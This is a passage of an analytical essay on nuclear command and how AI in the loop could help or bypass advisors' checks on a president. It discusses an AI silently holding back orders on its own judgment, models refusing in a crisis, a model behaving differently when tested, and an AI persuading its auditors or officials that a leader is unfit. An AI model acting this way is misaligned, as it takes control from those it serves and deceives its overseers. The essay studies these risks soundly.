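All of the proposals apply to the president's orders to use nuclear weapons, so none deals with advisors who act in the leader's place. A rule requiring the president's recorded approval for a worldwide nuclear alert would have mattered in October 1973. Officials would have had to wake Nixon or leave a record that they had not. Such a rule would need an exception for a president who could not be reached, and officials would be tempted to use that exception.

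In 1974, certification or a vice president's vote would have given Schlesinger less reason to improvise a nuclear check. But he said he feared troops in Washington, which none of these proposals covers.

The proposals would have made the most difference in January 2021. A vote would have given part of the decision to Pence, who had defied Trump over the electoral count on January 6. Certification would have relied partly on Miller, whom the Senate had not confirmed as defense secretary. None of the proposals would have changed Milley's calls to Li.

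Under the bill, he could have told his officers at the meeting that a first strike was illegal unless Congress had authorized it, and he would have been stating the law. Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had asked him that day whose judgment would decide what was illegal, and for a first strike the answer would have been Congress's.

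## How an AI in the loop could strengthen advisors' checks

US officials want AI to help detect attacks, plan strikes and explain a crisis, while a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons. That rule guards against a machine starting a nuclear war, but it does little to strengthen advisors' checks, because a president who decides without consulting any advisor still satisfies it. Whether an AI in the loop (a system placed between the president, the advisors and the forces) would help the advisors depends on what it does for them.

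### What AI does in nuclear command

In today's warning systems, software detects and tracks possible launches, and operators work out what they mean. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several projects that would automate more of this work. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or recognize a failing sensor from its odd readings.

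Strategic Command wants to use AI for more than warning. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, its head, Admiral Richard Correll, said that the first nation to use AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics, and command and control would have a "possibly existential advantage". He also said that the military should adopt AI in a way that preserves human judgment.

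The most obvious benefit for advisors would be time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that faster processing of warning data could give decision-makers longer to think. It also warns that if AI became good enough to track another country's nuclear forces, that country might doubt its ability to retaliate and build more weapons.

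If one AI system merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an error in that system affects both, and officers cannot check one against the other unless they can still see each separately.

### Whether the human-control rule still stands

In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025). The Biden administration's own rule was broader. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) forbade agencies to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" covers the briefing, where advisors do most of their work.

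Congress also addressed AI in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. As quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the policy is that AI should not compromise "the validation of communications from command authorities" or the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision takes positive human action. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's heading as a "Sense of Congress", so it is a statement of policy and probably not enforceable in court.

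Trump withdrew the Biden rule, at least on paper. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, rescinds the Biden memorandum that produced the framework, along with its "associated guidance". NSPM-11 never mentions nuclear weapons, but it orders a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, so the nuclear rule may have returned in a document the public can't read. The memorandum neither renews nor withdraws the understanding with China, and section 1638 remains law.

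Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change. Both presidents' documents hold human commanders responsible for what AI does. But Horowitz also asks whether anyone trusts this White House to implement such a policy.

Even where governments agree on the principle of human control, they have not agreed on what it means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by "human in the loop", "human on the loop" or "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025)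 argues that such agreements are unlikely because they would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections.

Congress may pass firmer limits. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the stalled defense bill would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require military AI systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and it would create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. This matters to advisors because the president usually chooses from prepared options, and AI that helped prepare them would have shaped the choice before anyone joined the call.

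### Which part of the check each aid helps

In the earlier example, an advisor had a 0.8 chance of learning about a reckless order in time, a 0.7 chance of judging it correctly and a 0.6 chance of getting officers to obey him. Four aids could each raise one of these figures. The sizes of the changes in the table are guesses, as were the starting figures.

| Aid | What changes | Reckless orders stopped | Justified orders blocked |
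|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 34% | 5% |
| Record of approvals | Obeyed: 0.6 to 0.7 | 39% | 6% |
| Notice to everyone at once | Learns in time: 0.8 to 0.95 | 40% | 6% |
| Second reading of a message | Judges correctly: 0.7 to 0.85; mistakes a justified order for a reckless one: 0.1 to 0.05 | 41% | 2% |
| Legal check that supports the objection | Obeyed: 0.6 to 0.75 | 42% | 6% |
| Legal check that clears the order | Obeyed: 0.6 to 0.4 | 22% | 3% |

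An aid to one step does little on its own, because the other two steps can still fail. Only the second reading both stops more reckless orders and blocks fewer justified ones, because better judgment helps an advisor tell them apart. Better notice or more obedience makes him more effective whether he is right or wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes the safer uses of AI as those with low stakes, time for human review, clear standards for judging performance, and a way for operators to isolate the system if it fails. By those criteria, keeping records and placing calls are much safer jobs for AI than interpreting a threat or judging legality.

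### A record of approvals: the 1973 alert

Nobody can change a tamper-evident record without leaving a trace. Usually, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later code. Several offices also keep copies. This is ordinary cryptography and needs no AI. An AI system could add speed by transcribing the discussion, matching each order to an approval and immediately flagging missing approvals.

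The log entry for 11:41 p.m. on October 24, 1973, would have said roughly that Moorer ordered a worldwide alert at Schlesinger's direction, without the president's approval. The order would still have been valid, but the officials would have seen in writing that the approval was missing while they could still wake Nixon. The reply to Brezhnev would have been even more awkward, since it went out in Nixon's name and the log would have shown nothing from him.

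Kissinger's telephone transcripts and Moorer's notes recorded much of the night, but they didn't restrain anyone because nobody with a reason to object could read them until long afterwards. A log would have to reach someone with a reason to object within minutes. With the vice presidency vacant, that probably meant sending it to the leaders of Congress, and it is hard to imagine Kissinger agreeing.

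A log would also preserve false entries. Haig could have typed "president approves" after Nixon merely waved his hand, and the entry would have looked far more reliable than Haig's memoirs do. Requiring a code from the president himself would solve this, except when officials could not reach him. If the chief of staff's office had run the system, Haig would have controlled the check on his own claims.

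A less obvious problem is that an enemy who broke into the log would learn at once that the president was asleep and his staff were acting without him. Another is that officials might stop saying sensitive things where the system could record them. Kissinger had not told Schlesinger about his assurances to the Israelis, so he would have been very unlikely to record them in a shared file.

### Notice to everyone at once: the fear of 1974

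In 1974 General Brown expected to bring any unusual order to Schlesinger's office himself. A notice system would replace that visit. As soon as a command center received a nuclear order or a request for options, the system would send the same message to the defense secretary, the chairman, the head of Strategic Command and the lawyers, and it would try a deputy whenever someone failed to answer.

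Blair complained that alerts often failed to reach key advisors. That problem has more to do with telephones and schedules than with intelligence, so a good automatic dialer could solve much of it. AI might help with less routine tasks, such as working out who is acting for an official on a plane, or bringing someone who joins late up to date in 20 seconds.

Automatic notice would have suited Schlesinger better than his own instruction. It doesn't hold back orders or give anyone a veto, so it would not count as rerouting. A president could approve it openly, and it would carry over to the next defense secretary without a private meeting.

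But the system would have missed Schlesinger's main fear, a direct call from the White House to a Marine commander, because it would have covered only the orders that entered it. A nuclear order has to pass through a command center because the crews need its codes, while a general can move a battalion after a phone call. To cover such calls, the Pentagon would have had to require every base to report direct orders from the White House. That rule would have put part of what Schlesinger said he told commanders into written, lawful form.

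The notice should go out alongside the launch message and never delay it. If the system waited for replies, a dead phone could stop a justified retaliation. The notice would also give an attacker something new to forge. A false notice that the president had ordered a strike would bring the whole leadership onto one call in a panic, and an adversary who intercepted it might believe it.

The president's staff could defeat the system most quietly by changing its distribution list. A president who can already direct messages around the chairman could presumably take him off the list too. The president could still order such changes, but the system could announce each one to everyone on the old list, including the person removed.

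### A second reading of Brezhnev's letter

The group had 101 minutes between the arrival of Brezhnev's written letter and the alert order, ample time for a second reading. A present-day language model can compare a letter with years of earlier correspondence in moments, and the comparison might well have shown that this one read more like an offer than an ultimatum. Everything the model would have needed was on paper and available to the group.

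The group did not know the reason for Brezhnev's anger, which Kissinger had not shared. A model that had only the group's papers might have given a less alarmed reading of the letter, but it would not have known the reason either. A model with access to the State Department's cables could have found the one in which Kissinger offered the Israelis extra time. But Kissinger controlled that access in 1973, so he would have determined how useful the model's reading was.

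A second model from another company would not have fixed this, because two models given the same incomplete files are likely to make the same mistake, much like two advisors who rely on the same briefing. NSPM-11 calls for the rapid adoption of advanced models from several vendors, which might reduce the errors specific to any one model.

A more confident reading would not always have been better. No evidence in Washington that night proved that the threat was a bluff, so a system that called it one would have been right partly by luck. The useful answer was that the letter looked at least as much like a protest as a pretext, and that someone should ask what Moscow was protesting. Agahi warns that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat, so that its assessments sway decisions without accounting for what it doesn't know. The 2024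 framework partly addressed this problem by banning intelligence reports based solely on AI without a clear warning to the reader. Trump rescinded that rule with the rest.

A government that expects a machine to read its letters could also test its drafts on similar models until the models rated a threat as harmless or a bluff as serious. An advisor who had stopped reading the original letters would be easier to fool than Kissinger was.

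### Facts and law within the decision time

Suppose that on the evening of January 8, 2021, Trump had ordered one of the black book's nuclear strike options against Iran, the country Milley had mentioned to Pelosi. Lawyers would have reviewed that option long before, and nobody would have reopened the legal question unless someone noticed that circumstances had changed.

AI could reasonably be given the job of noticing when the assumptions behind a nuclear option no longer hold. A system could list the assumptions behind each option and continually compare them with current information, such as whether the site is still in use, how many people live nearby, which way the wind would carry fallout, whether there is evidence of an imminent attack, and whether Congress has authorized force. It would run before any crisis, so the conference could see in seconds what had changed. An advisor who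 says that 40,000 refugees have moved next to the target since the last review is more likely to be listened to than one who says the order feels wrong.

A program that judged orders "lawful" or "unlawful" would need a threshold, but the 2017 Senate hearing left open how strict the legal test is. Whoever set the threshold would be privately deciding a question that the senators and witnesses could not resolve in public. If the president's lawyers set it, the program would clear almost every order.

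A verdict of "lawful" could also weaken the advisors when an order is lawful but reckless. An advisor might say in the conference that the strike would start a nuclear war, while the officers would see on a screen that it complied with the law. Officers who might have hesitated would then have a reason to go ahead, which is why the last row of the table shows the check doing worse than no aid. The system should therefore list the changed facts and the open questions and leave out the verdict.

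The list is unreliable if the facts in it are wrong. On February 28, 2026, a strike during the US-Israeli war against Iran hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as a warning about acting on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. If a database labels a school as a military building, an AI checking proportionality will approve the strike faster than a lawyer would. The 2024 framework had banned AI estimates of civilian casualties unless agencies tested the systems rigorously and trained staff took responsibility for the results.

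Speed makes checking harder. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) points out that people who want a human in the loop usually have someone like Petrov in mind. Keating argues that an intelligence failure involving AI, reported by CNN in September 2026, shows the limits of relying on such a person. Petrov doubted a warning from a machine he knew well, but an official with six minutes and a fluent summary has less to be suspicious of. When missiles are incoming, the legal part of the check is therefore nearly useless, and the check's best use would be to show whether radar and satellites independently detect the same thing.

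### When the developer sets the limits

All of these aids leave the decision to people. A developer could go further by forbidding some uses of its model or training the model to refuse them. A dispute in 2026 tested how the US government would respond.

The AI company Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither limit concerned nuclear weapons. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the Pentagon demanded to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic would not drop the limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and a legal battle followed.

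NSPM-11 then made the Pentagon's position policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, or disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

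An AI company's usage limit somewhat resembles what Schlesinger and Milley did, since someone with no authority over the government's orders chooses to restrain it. But the limit is a written term that the government knows about in advance, which makes it more a condition of sale than an informal check. It also restricts only a tool, so a president whose officers can't use one company's model can still launch with the codes and the crews. The Pentagon replaced the supplier that defied it, much as McKeon expected a president to replace a defiant commander.

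A model that refused during a crisis would be a stronger check than a contract term, because nobody could find another supplier in six minutes. That might be desirable if a president ordered a lawful but reckless first strike. Unlike a general, the model would have no career to protect, and the president couldn't replace it with a more compliant one during the call.

The same refusal would block a justified order just as effectively. A model may be unable to tell an exercise from a war, or a first strike from retaliation, if it knows only what someone has typed into it. An adversary who learned what triggers a refusal could try to provoke one as part of an attack. Officers refuse one at a time, each for his own reasons, but copies of one model in Omaha, the Pentagon and the White House would tend to refuse together, so a mistaken refusal would disrupt launch planning more widely than any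 group of advisors could.

The government could also remove the refusal beforehand. NSPM-11 requires steerability, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". An agency that follows the memorandum would presumably reject a model that refused lawful orders or have it retrained. Illegal orders are different, at least on paper, because the memorandum also requires AI to operate within the law and defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective". A system that flagged an order as possibly illegal would fit that text quite well.

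Nguyen thinks the dispute left open the separate question of who should set the limits, and he would give that authority to Congress. Rubio's argument about voters applies more strongly to a company than to a general, because the Senate confirms generals and nobody outside the company chooses its executives. But a company that refuses to sell a tool for some purpose doesn't take away any power the president had before the tool existed.

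The safest way for an AI system to refuse a nuclear order is probably to object without blocking it. The system would show the objection, and the facts behind it, to everyone in the decision conference at the same moment. An officer could act on the objection or ignore it, and the system would log that the officer had seen it.

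## How an AI in the loop could bypass or misuse advisors' checks

An AI system useful enough to help advisors check a leader is also well placed to bypass them, because it handles messages before people do and officers act on what it produces. In the past, these checks often depended on one person's hesitation or one person's account of what the leader wanted, so trouble would probably come at those points.

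### When nobody is left to hesitate

Some of the restraint in nuclear history came from people whose job did not require it. Procedure required Petrov to pass on an attack warning, but he called it a false alarm. When General Brown read out Schlesinger's instruction in 1974, the chiefs were so surprised that they may never have agreed to it, so their reaction was a check on Schlesinger too.

Automation can remove these people without anyone deciding to abolish a safeguard. Suppose a program, instead of a duty officer, turned the president's authenticated order into the launch message. In the running example, an advisor who objects has a 0.6 chance that officers will obey him. If the program has no way to enter an objection, his chance of stopping a reckless order falls from 34 percent to zero. If it accepts every objection, the chance rises to 56 percent, but he also blocks 8 percent of justified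 orders instead of 5. Whoever wrote that part of the program would decide in advance, and probably in secret, whether advisors could informally block an order.

Rerouting would also become easier. Schlesinger needed Brown, the chiefs and the duty officers to go along with him, but a routing rule in a message system needs only one cooperative administrator and works at any hour.

Current US policy keeps a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that requirement would not prevent much of this. An officer who presses a key to confirm whatever a program has prepared is still taking a positive human action.

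Some governments may even want to remove human hesitation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment on British members of parliament and the British public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. They found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when an automated system would carry it out. The scenario was hypothetical, and a real government would have to convince its enemy that the automation existed. But the incentive is plausible, since a machine can't reconsider a threat. Even the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, built to guarantee retaliation if the leadership was cut off, kept a person involved by passing the authority to a lower-level official.

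Horowitz (2026) expects states to use AI less dangerously when they are confident that they can retaliate after a first strike. If so, the United States, whose submarines give it that confidence, has less reason than most states to take people out of the loop.

### Whether people still doubt the machine

Keeping people in the process helps only if they keep thinking for themselves. The usual worry is automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's advice. Recent experiments on soldiers are somewhat reassuring.

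Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadet then usually saw an opinion from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers had randomly made right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

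Of all trials in the easier rounds, where a careful look gave the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. Looking only at trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 45 percent of trials.

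*Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), points the same way. The study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The gap closed when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

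Officers would probably be very wary of an AI that recommended a nuclear strike, since no other strike threatens more civilians. The same wariness could lead them to reject good advice. In 1973, the men in the Situation Room might well have ignored a model that correctly read Brezhnev's letter as a protest. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

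The experiments carry over less well in other respects. The cadets' results come from rounds in which they could check the answer by looking, which nobody can do with a foreign leader's intentions. The design also could not capture the error of doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm, which matters a great deal for the aids that would help advisors most. A log that flags missing approvals, or a list of facts that have changed since the lawyers reviewed a strike, fails when it leaves something out, and tired officials may take an empty list to mean that all is well. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more errors of this general kind with a machine that is nearly always right, because they stop checking it.

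Senior leaders may also be easier to mislead than the cadets. The cadets' advantage probably comes partly from their training, and a president or White House aide may have had none. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which reported the original nine-country experiment, found that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to over-trust it.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to rate their trust in military AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, they trusted fully autonomous systems less (0.59 on average) than systems that collect intelligence (0.68). But in a nuclear decision, an AI that collects intelligence could do as much harm as one that acts alone, because the decision depends so heavily on the picture people have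 of the other side.

### One picture for everyone

Even properly skeptical advisors can all make the same mistake if they rely on the same source. In October 1973, most of the advisors depended on Kissinger to know what the Israelis had been told. If an AI system prepared briefings for the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs from one set of files, they would depend on it in the same way every day. The system could leave something out without having a motive to do so.

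Using more copies of the system does not help much, because they tend to make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one language model forecast the answers to 50 questions in a simulated market. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters a group is equivalent to is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation between copies was about 0.68, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / 7.1, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6 percent of the questions right, no better than one copy alone, which got 70.2 percent.

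*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that buying models from several companies is a weak remedy for shared errors. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. At that level of correlation, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. The models are now old, and some may have seen a few of the answers in training.

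*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a fair objection to figures like these. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither depends on the other, so how much agreement is too much depends on the baseline chosen. That choice matters if the aim is to blame the companies for building similar models, but much less to an advisor, because reading an adversary in a crisis is a hard question and the models would be wrong together whatever the reason. The correlation might also be higher in a crisis than in a forecasting test, since the models would all be working from the same secret files.

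In the running example, all the advisors learn of a reckless order from a single report, which has a 0.8 chance of arriving. The table shows the chance that at least one of them stops the order when each makes up their own mind, and when all of them judge from one AI briefing.

| Number of advisors | Each makes his own judgment | All judge from one AI briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 53% | 47% |
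| 5 | 75% | 55% |
| 10 | 80% | 56% |

With a shared briefing, advisors after the second add almost no protection. Even these figures overstate the protection if the president has read the same briefing. An advisor's 0.7 chance of recognizing a reckless order assumes that he sees something the president has missed or ignored. An order based on a false briefing will look justified to everyone who has read that briefing.

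People who consult the same AI also make more similar decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants made 30 kinds of decisions, and talking to an AI model moved their decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though its responses tended to favor what they were already inclined to do. For most purposes this convergence is good because it reduces polarization, but it is a risk in a decision conference, where a lone dissenter often makes everyone else reconsider.

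Advisors may benefit from practicing with an AI and then judging without it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) studied people learning to diagnose cancer. One group had an AI's help with the first 15 cases and none with the next 15. On those later cases, the group's combined verdict was right 93.2 percent of the time, against 82.1 percent for people who never had the AI. The members' mistakes also overlapped less. The results depended on how the AI was introduced, since another method made individuals more accurate but left their mistakes slightly more alike than those of people without it. Learners can be shown the right diagnosis in a cancer case, but rarely the right reading of a diplomatic letter. Still, having each advisor write down a reading of a message before seeing the AI's would take little effort.

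Another option is to show advisors where several models disagree, but this has limits. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people did tasks such as predicting income and whether offenders would commit another crime. Seeing the advice of three AIs mostly made them more accurate, but a near-even split among five left them uncertain and undermined their decisions.

A shared failure in another country's warning systems could be just as dangerous to the United States. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that China's ambition to fuse its sensor data could undermine the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor. It adds that Chinese research on false alarms focuses on technical fixes and lacks specific proposals for reducing the political risks.

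### A voice that sounds like the leader's

In October 1973 Haig alone carried messages between Nixon and the Situation Room. An AI assistant that passed on a leader's wishes would have the same role, and it could distort them without anyone intending it. A human aide knows that a wave of the hand is vague, even if he chooses to ignore that, but a program that has to fill in a form might record it as approval.

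Someone could also use AI to imitate the leader. Even a perfect copy of the president's voice would not supply the code needed for a launch, but an alert or a letter like those of 1973 needs no code. The forger would need to fool only one trusted aide, who would then assure the commanders in good faith that the president had consented.

The public evidence on this danger consists of warnings without measurements. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), a reposted opinion article, argues that AI-made disinformation gains influence because its makers can tailor it to weaknesses in nuclear command and warning systems and so shape early assessments. NTI (2025) lists AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security among the main new risks. Neither source shows how often a forgery would get past officials who know the leader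 well.

Good forgeries would also make real orders easier to doubt. An officer who disliked an order could say he suspected it was fake, and a president who regretted an order could deny giving it. Nixon claimed the 1973 alert as his own, but a later president might find it convenient to disown one.

Most of the remedies are old ones. An aide can call the leader back on a known line, two people can listen, and the president's code could be required for worldwide alerts as well as launches. Betts and Waxman's proposed certificate from the defense secretary would also help, provided the secretary had actually spoken to the president.

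### Persuading advisors that a sound leader is unfit

Anyone who could convince the advisors that a sound leader was unfit might get them to act around that leader without tampering with the launch system. The standard of proof has been low before. In 1973 Kissinger and Haig left Nixon out based on an emotional phone call and each other's opinion.

AI systems are now very good at changing minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after an AI or a human tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Among people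 who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it had beaten them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

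Some of this would carry over to a crisis. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the officials of October 1973 had far longer. The effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months, but that would not help if officials made the decision the same night.

In other ways the experiments probably overstate the danger. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy by text with a stranger, and little depended on their answers. Advisors know the leader personally and can check on the leader in person. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. Haig was that kind of persuader. An AI might therefore do more harm by supplying a trusted aide with arguments than by arguing with the group directly.

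The arguments could rest entirely on real incidents. Every president forgets names, loses his temper and has bad nights, so a system that searched years of recordings could assemble a frightening file. A file on Nixon that included Admiral Zumwalt's alarm after their December 1973 meeting, but left out Admiral Moorer's calmer impression, would be truthful but badly misleading.

A foreign government or a domestic rival might want to build such a file. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI with its own aims could try to persuade the people assigned to audit it. An AI that aimed to sideline a particular leader could presumably try to persuade advisors too, though the paper's experiments did not test this.

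Two rules would help. AI summaries about a leader's condition should be short, since length and speed gave the AI its advantage. And nobody should act around a leader on the grounds that he is unfit until at least two people have seen him in person that day. In 1973, the second rule would only have required someone to wake the president. A leader who really was unfit could refuse to see anyone, but officials could treat the refusal as evidence.

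### An AI that holds back orders

An AI could also act around the leader on its own initiative. For example, a system that relays orders might judge one disastrous and hold it, or send it to the defense secretary first.

The case for letting an AI hold orders starts from the same premises as the case for a last human restraint. The AI even has an advantage over a human advisor, because it would handle every order and would not need anyone to obey it. With the same judgment as the advisor in the example, it would stop 70 percent of reckless orders, compared with his 34 percent, but it would also block 10 percent of justified ones. A vice president's vote on a first strike has the same rates when there are hours to find the vice president. An AI with the power to hold orders would therefore be a second vote in practice, though not in law, and the people who trained it would have cast that vote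 in advance.

The 0.7 for judgment is the weakest part of this. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a simulated crisis, or running it again, changed what models decided. It also reports that the norm against nuclear use did not hold models back when they led opposing states in a simulation, so an AI's judgment may not lean towards restraint. Humans are inconsistent too, and running the system many times and holding an order only if every run agreed would fix the inconsistency. It would not fix errors that all the runs share, so ten runs may be little more reliable than one.

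Testing the system in advance might not show whether it would bypass or misuse advisors' checks. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect named in its title, so a model's judgments in a test may differ from its judgments in use. And a study of what a model chooses when asked for a decision does not show how often a model told to pass on an order would hold it instead.

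Accountability is a harder problem, because an officer refuses openly and can face a court for it, while an AI could hold an order silently. The president would then believe that his order had gone out, and he might tell allies or the enemy so. Defenders could require the AI to announce every hold. They could also ask Congress to authorize the holds, which would answer the complaint that nobody gave the machine this power. But the AI would then be applying a rule that Congress made, and the vice president, who answers to voters, could apply the same rule. That argument supports giving a second official a vote, but not letting a machine override the leader on its own judgment.

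An AI that overrides a leader to prevent a strike might also override one to escalate, as advisors did in 1973.

The defenders' best example is a plainly illegal order, such as one to destroy a civilization. An officer must refuse that order, and it seems perverse to build a relay that would pass it on. I find this persuasive only as a case for letting the AI decline its own part and say so to everyone on the call. Declining amounts to a veto if the AI is the only route from the president to the crews. With a second route operated by people, the AI could decline and officers, who answer for their choices, would still decide what to do.

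Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants the company's most advanced systems to be subordinate and controllable. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

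These rules are sensible for an office assistant, but they leave two gaps in nuclear command. Failing at a task is normally the cautious choice, but failing to relay an order to retaliate blocks the order. The rules also depend on it being clear which human is in control. In the summer of 1974, when Schlesinger was by his own account rerouting White House orders, a model that had to accept human control would still have needed a way to determine whether to follow him or the White House.

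By law, the president ranks above the secretary of defense in the chain of command. An AI model that followed that chain strictly would have ignored any instruction from Schlesinger to hold a nuclear order from Nixon. It would also have relayed the October 1973 alert without question, because that order came through the usual channel.
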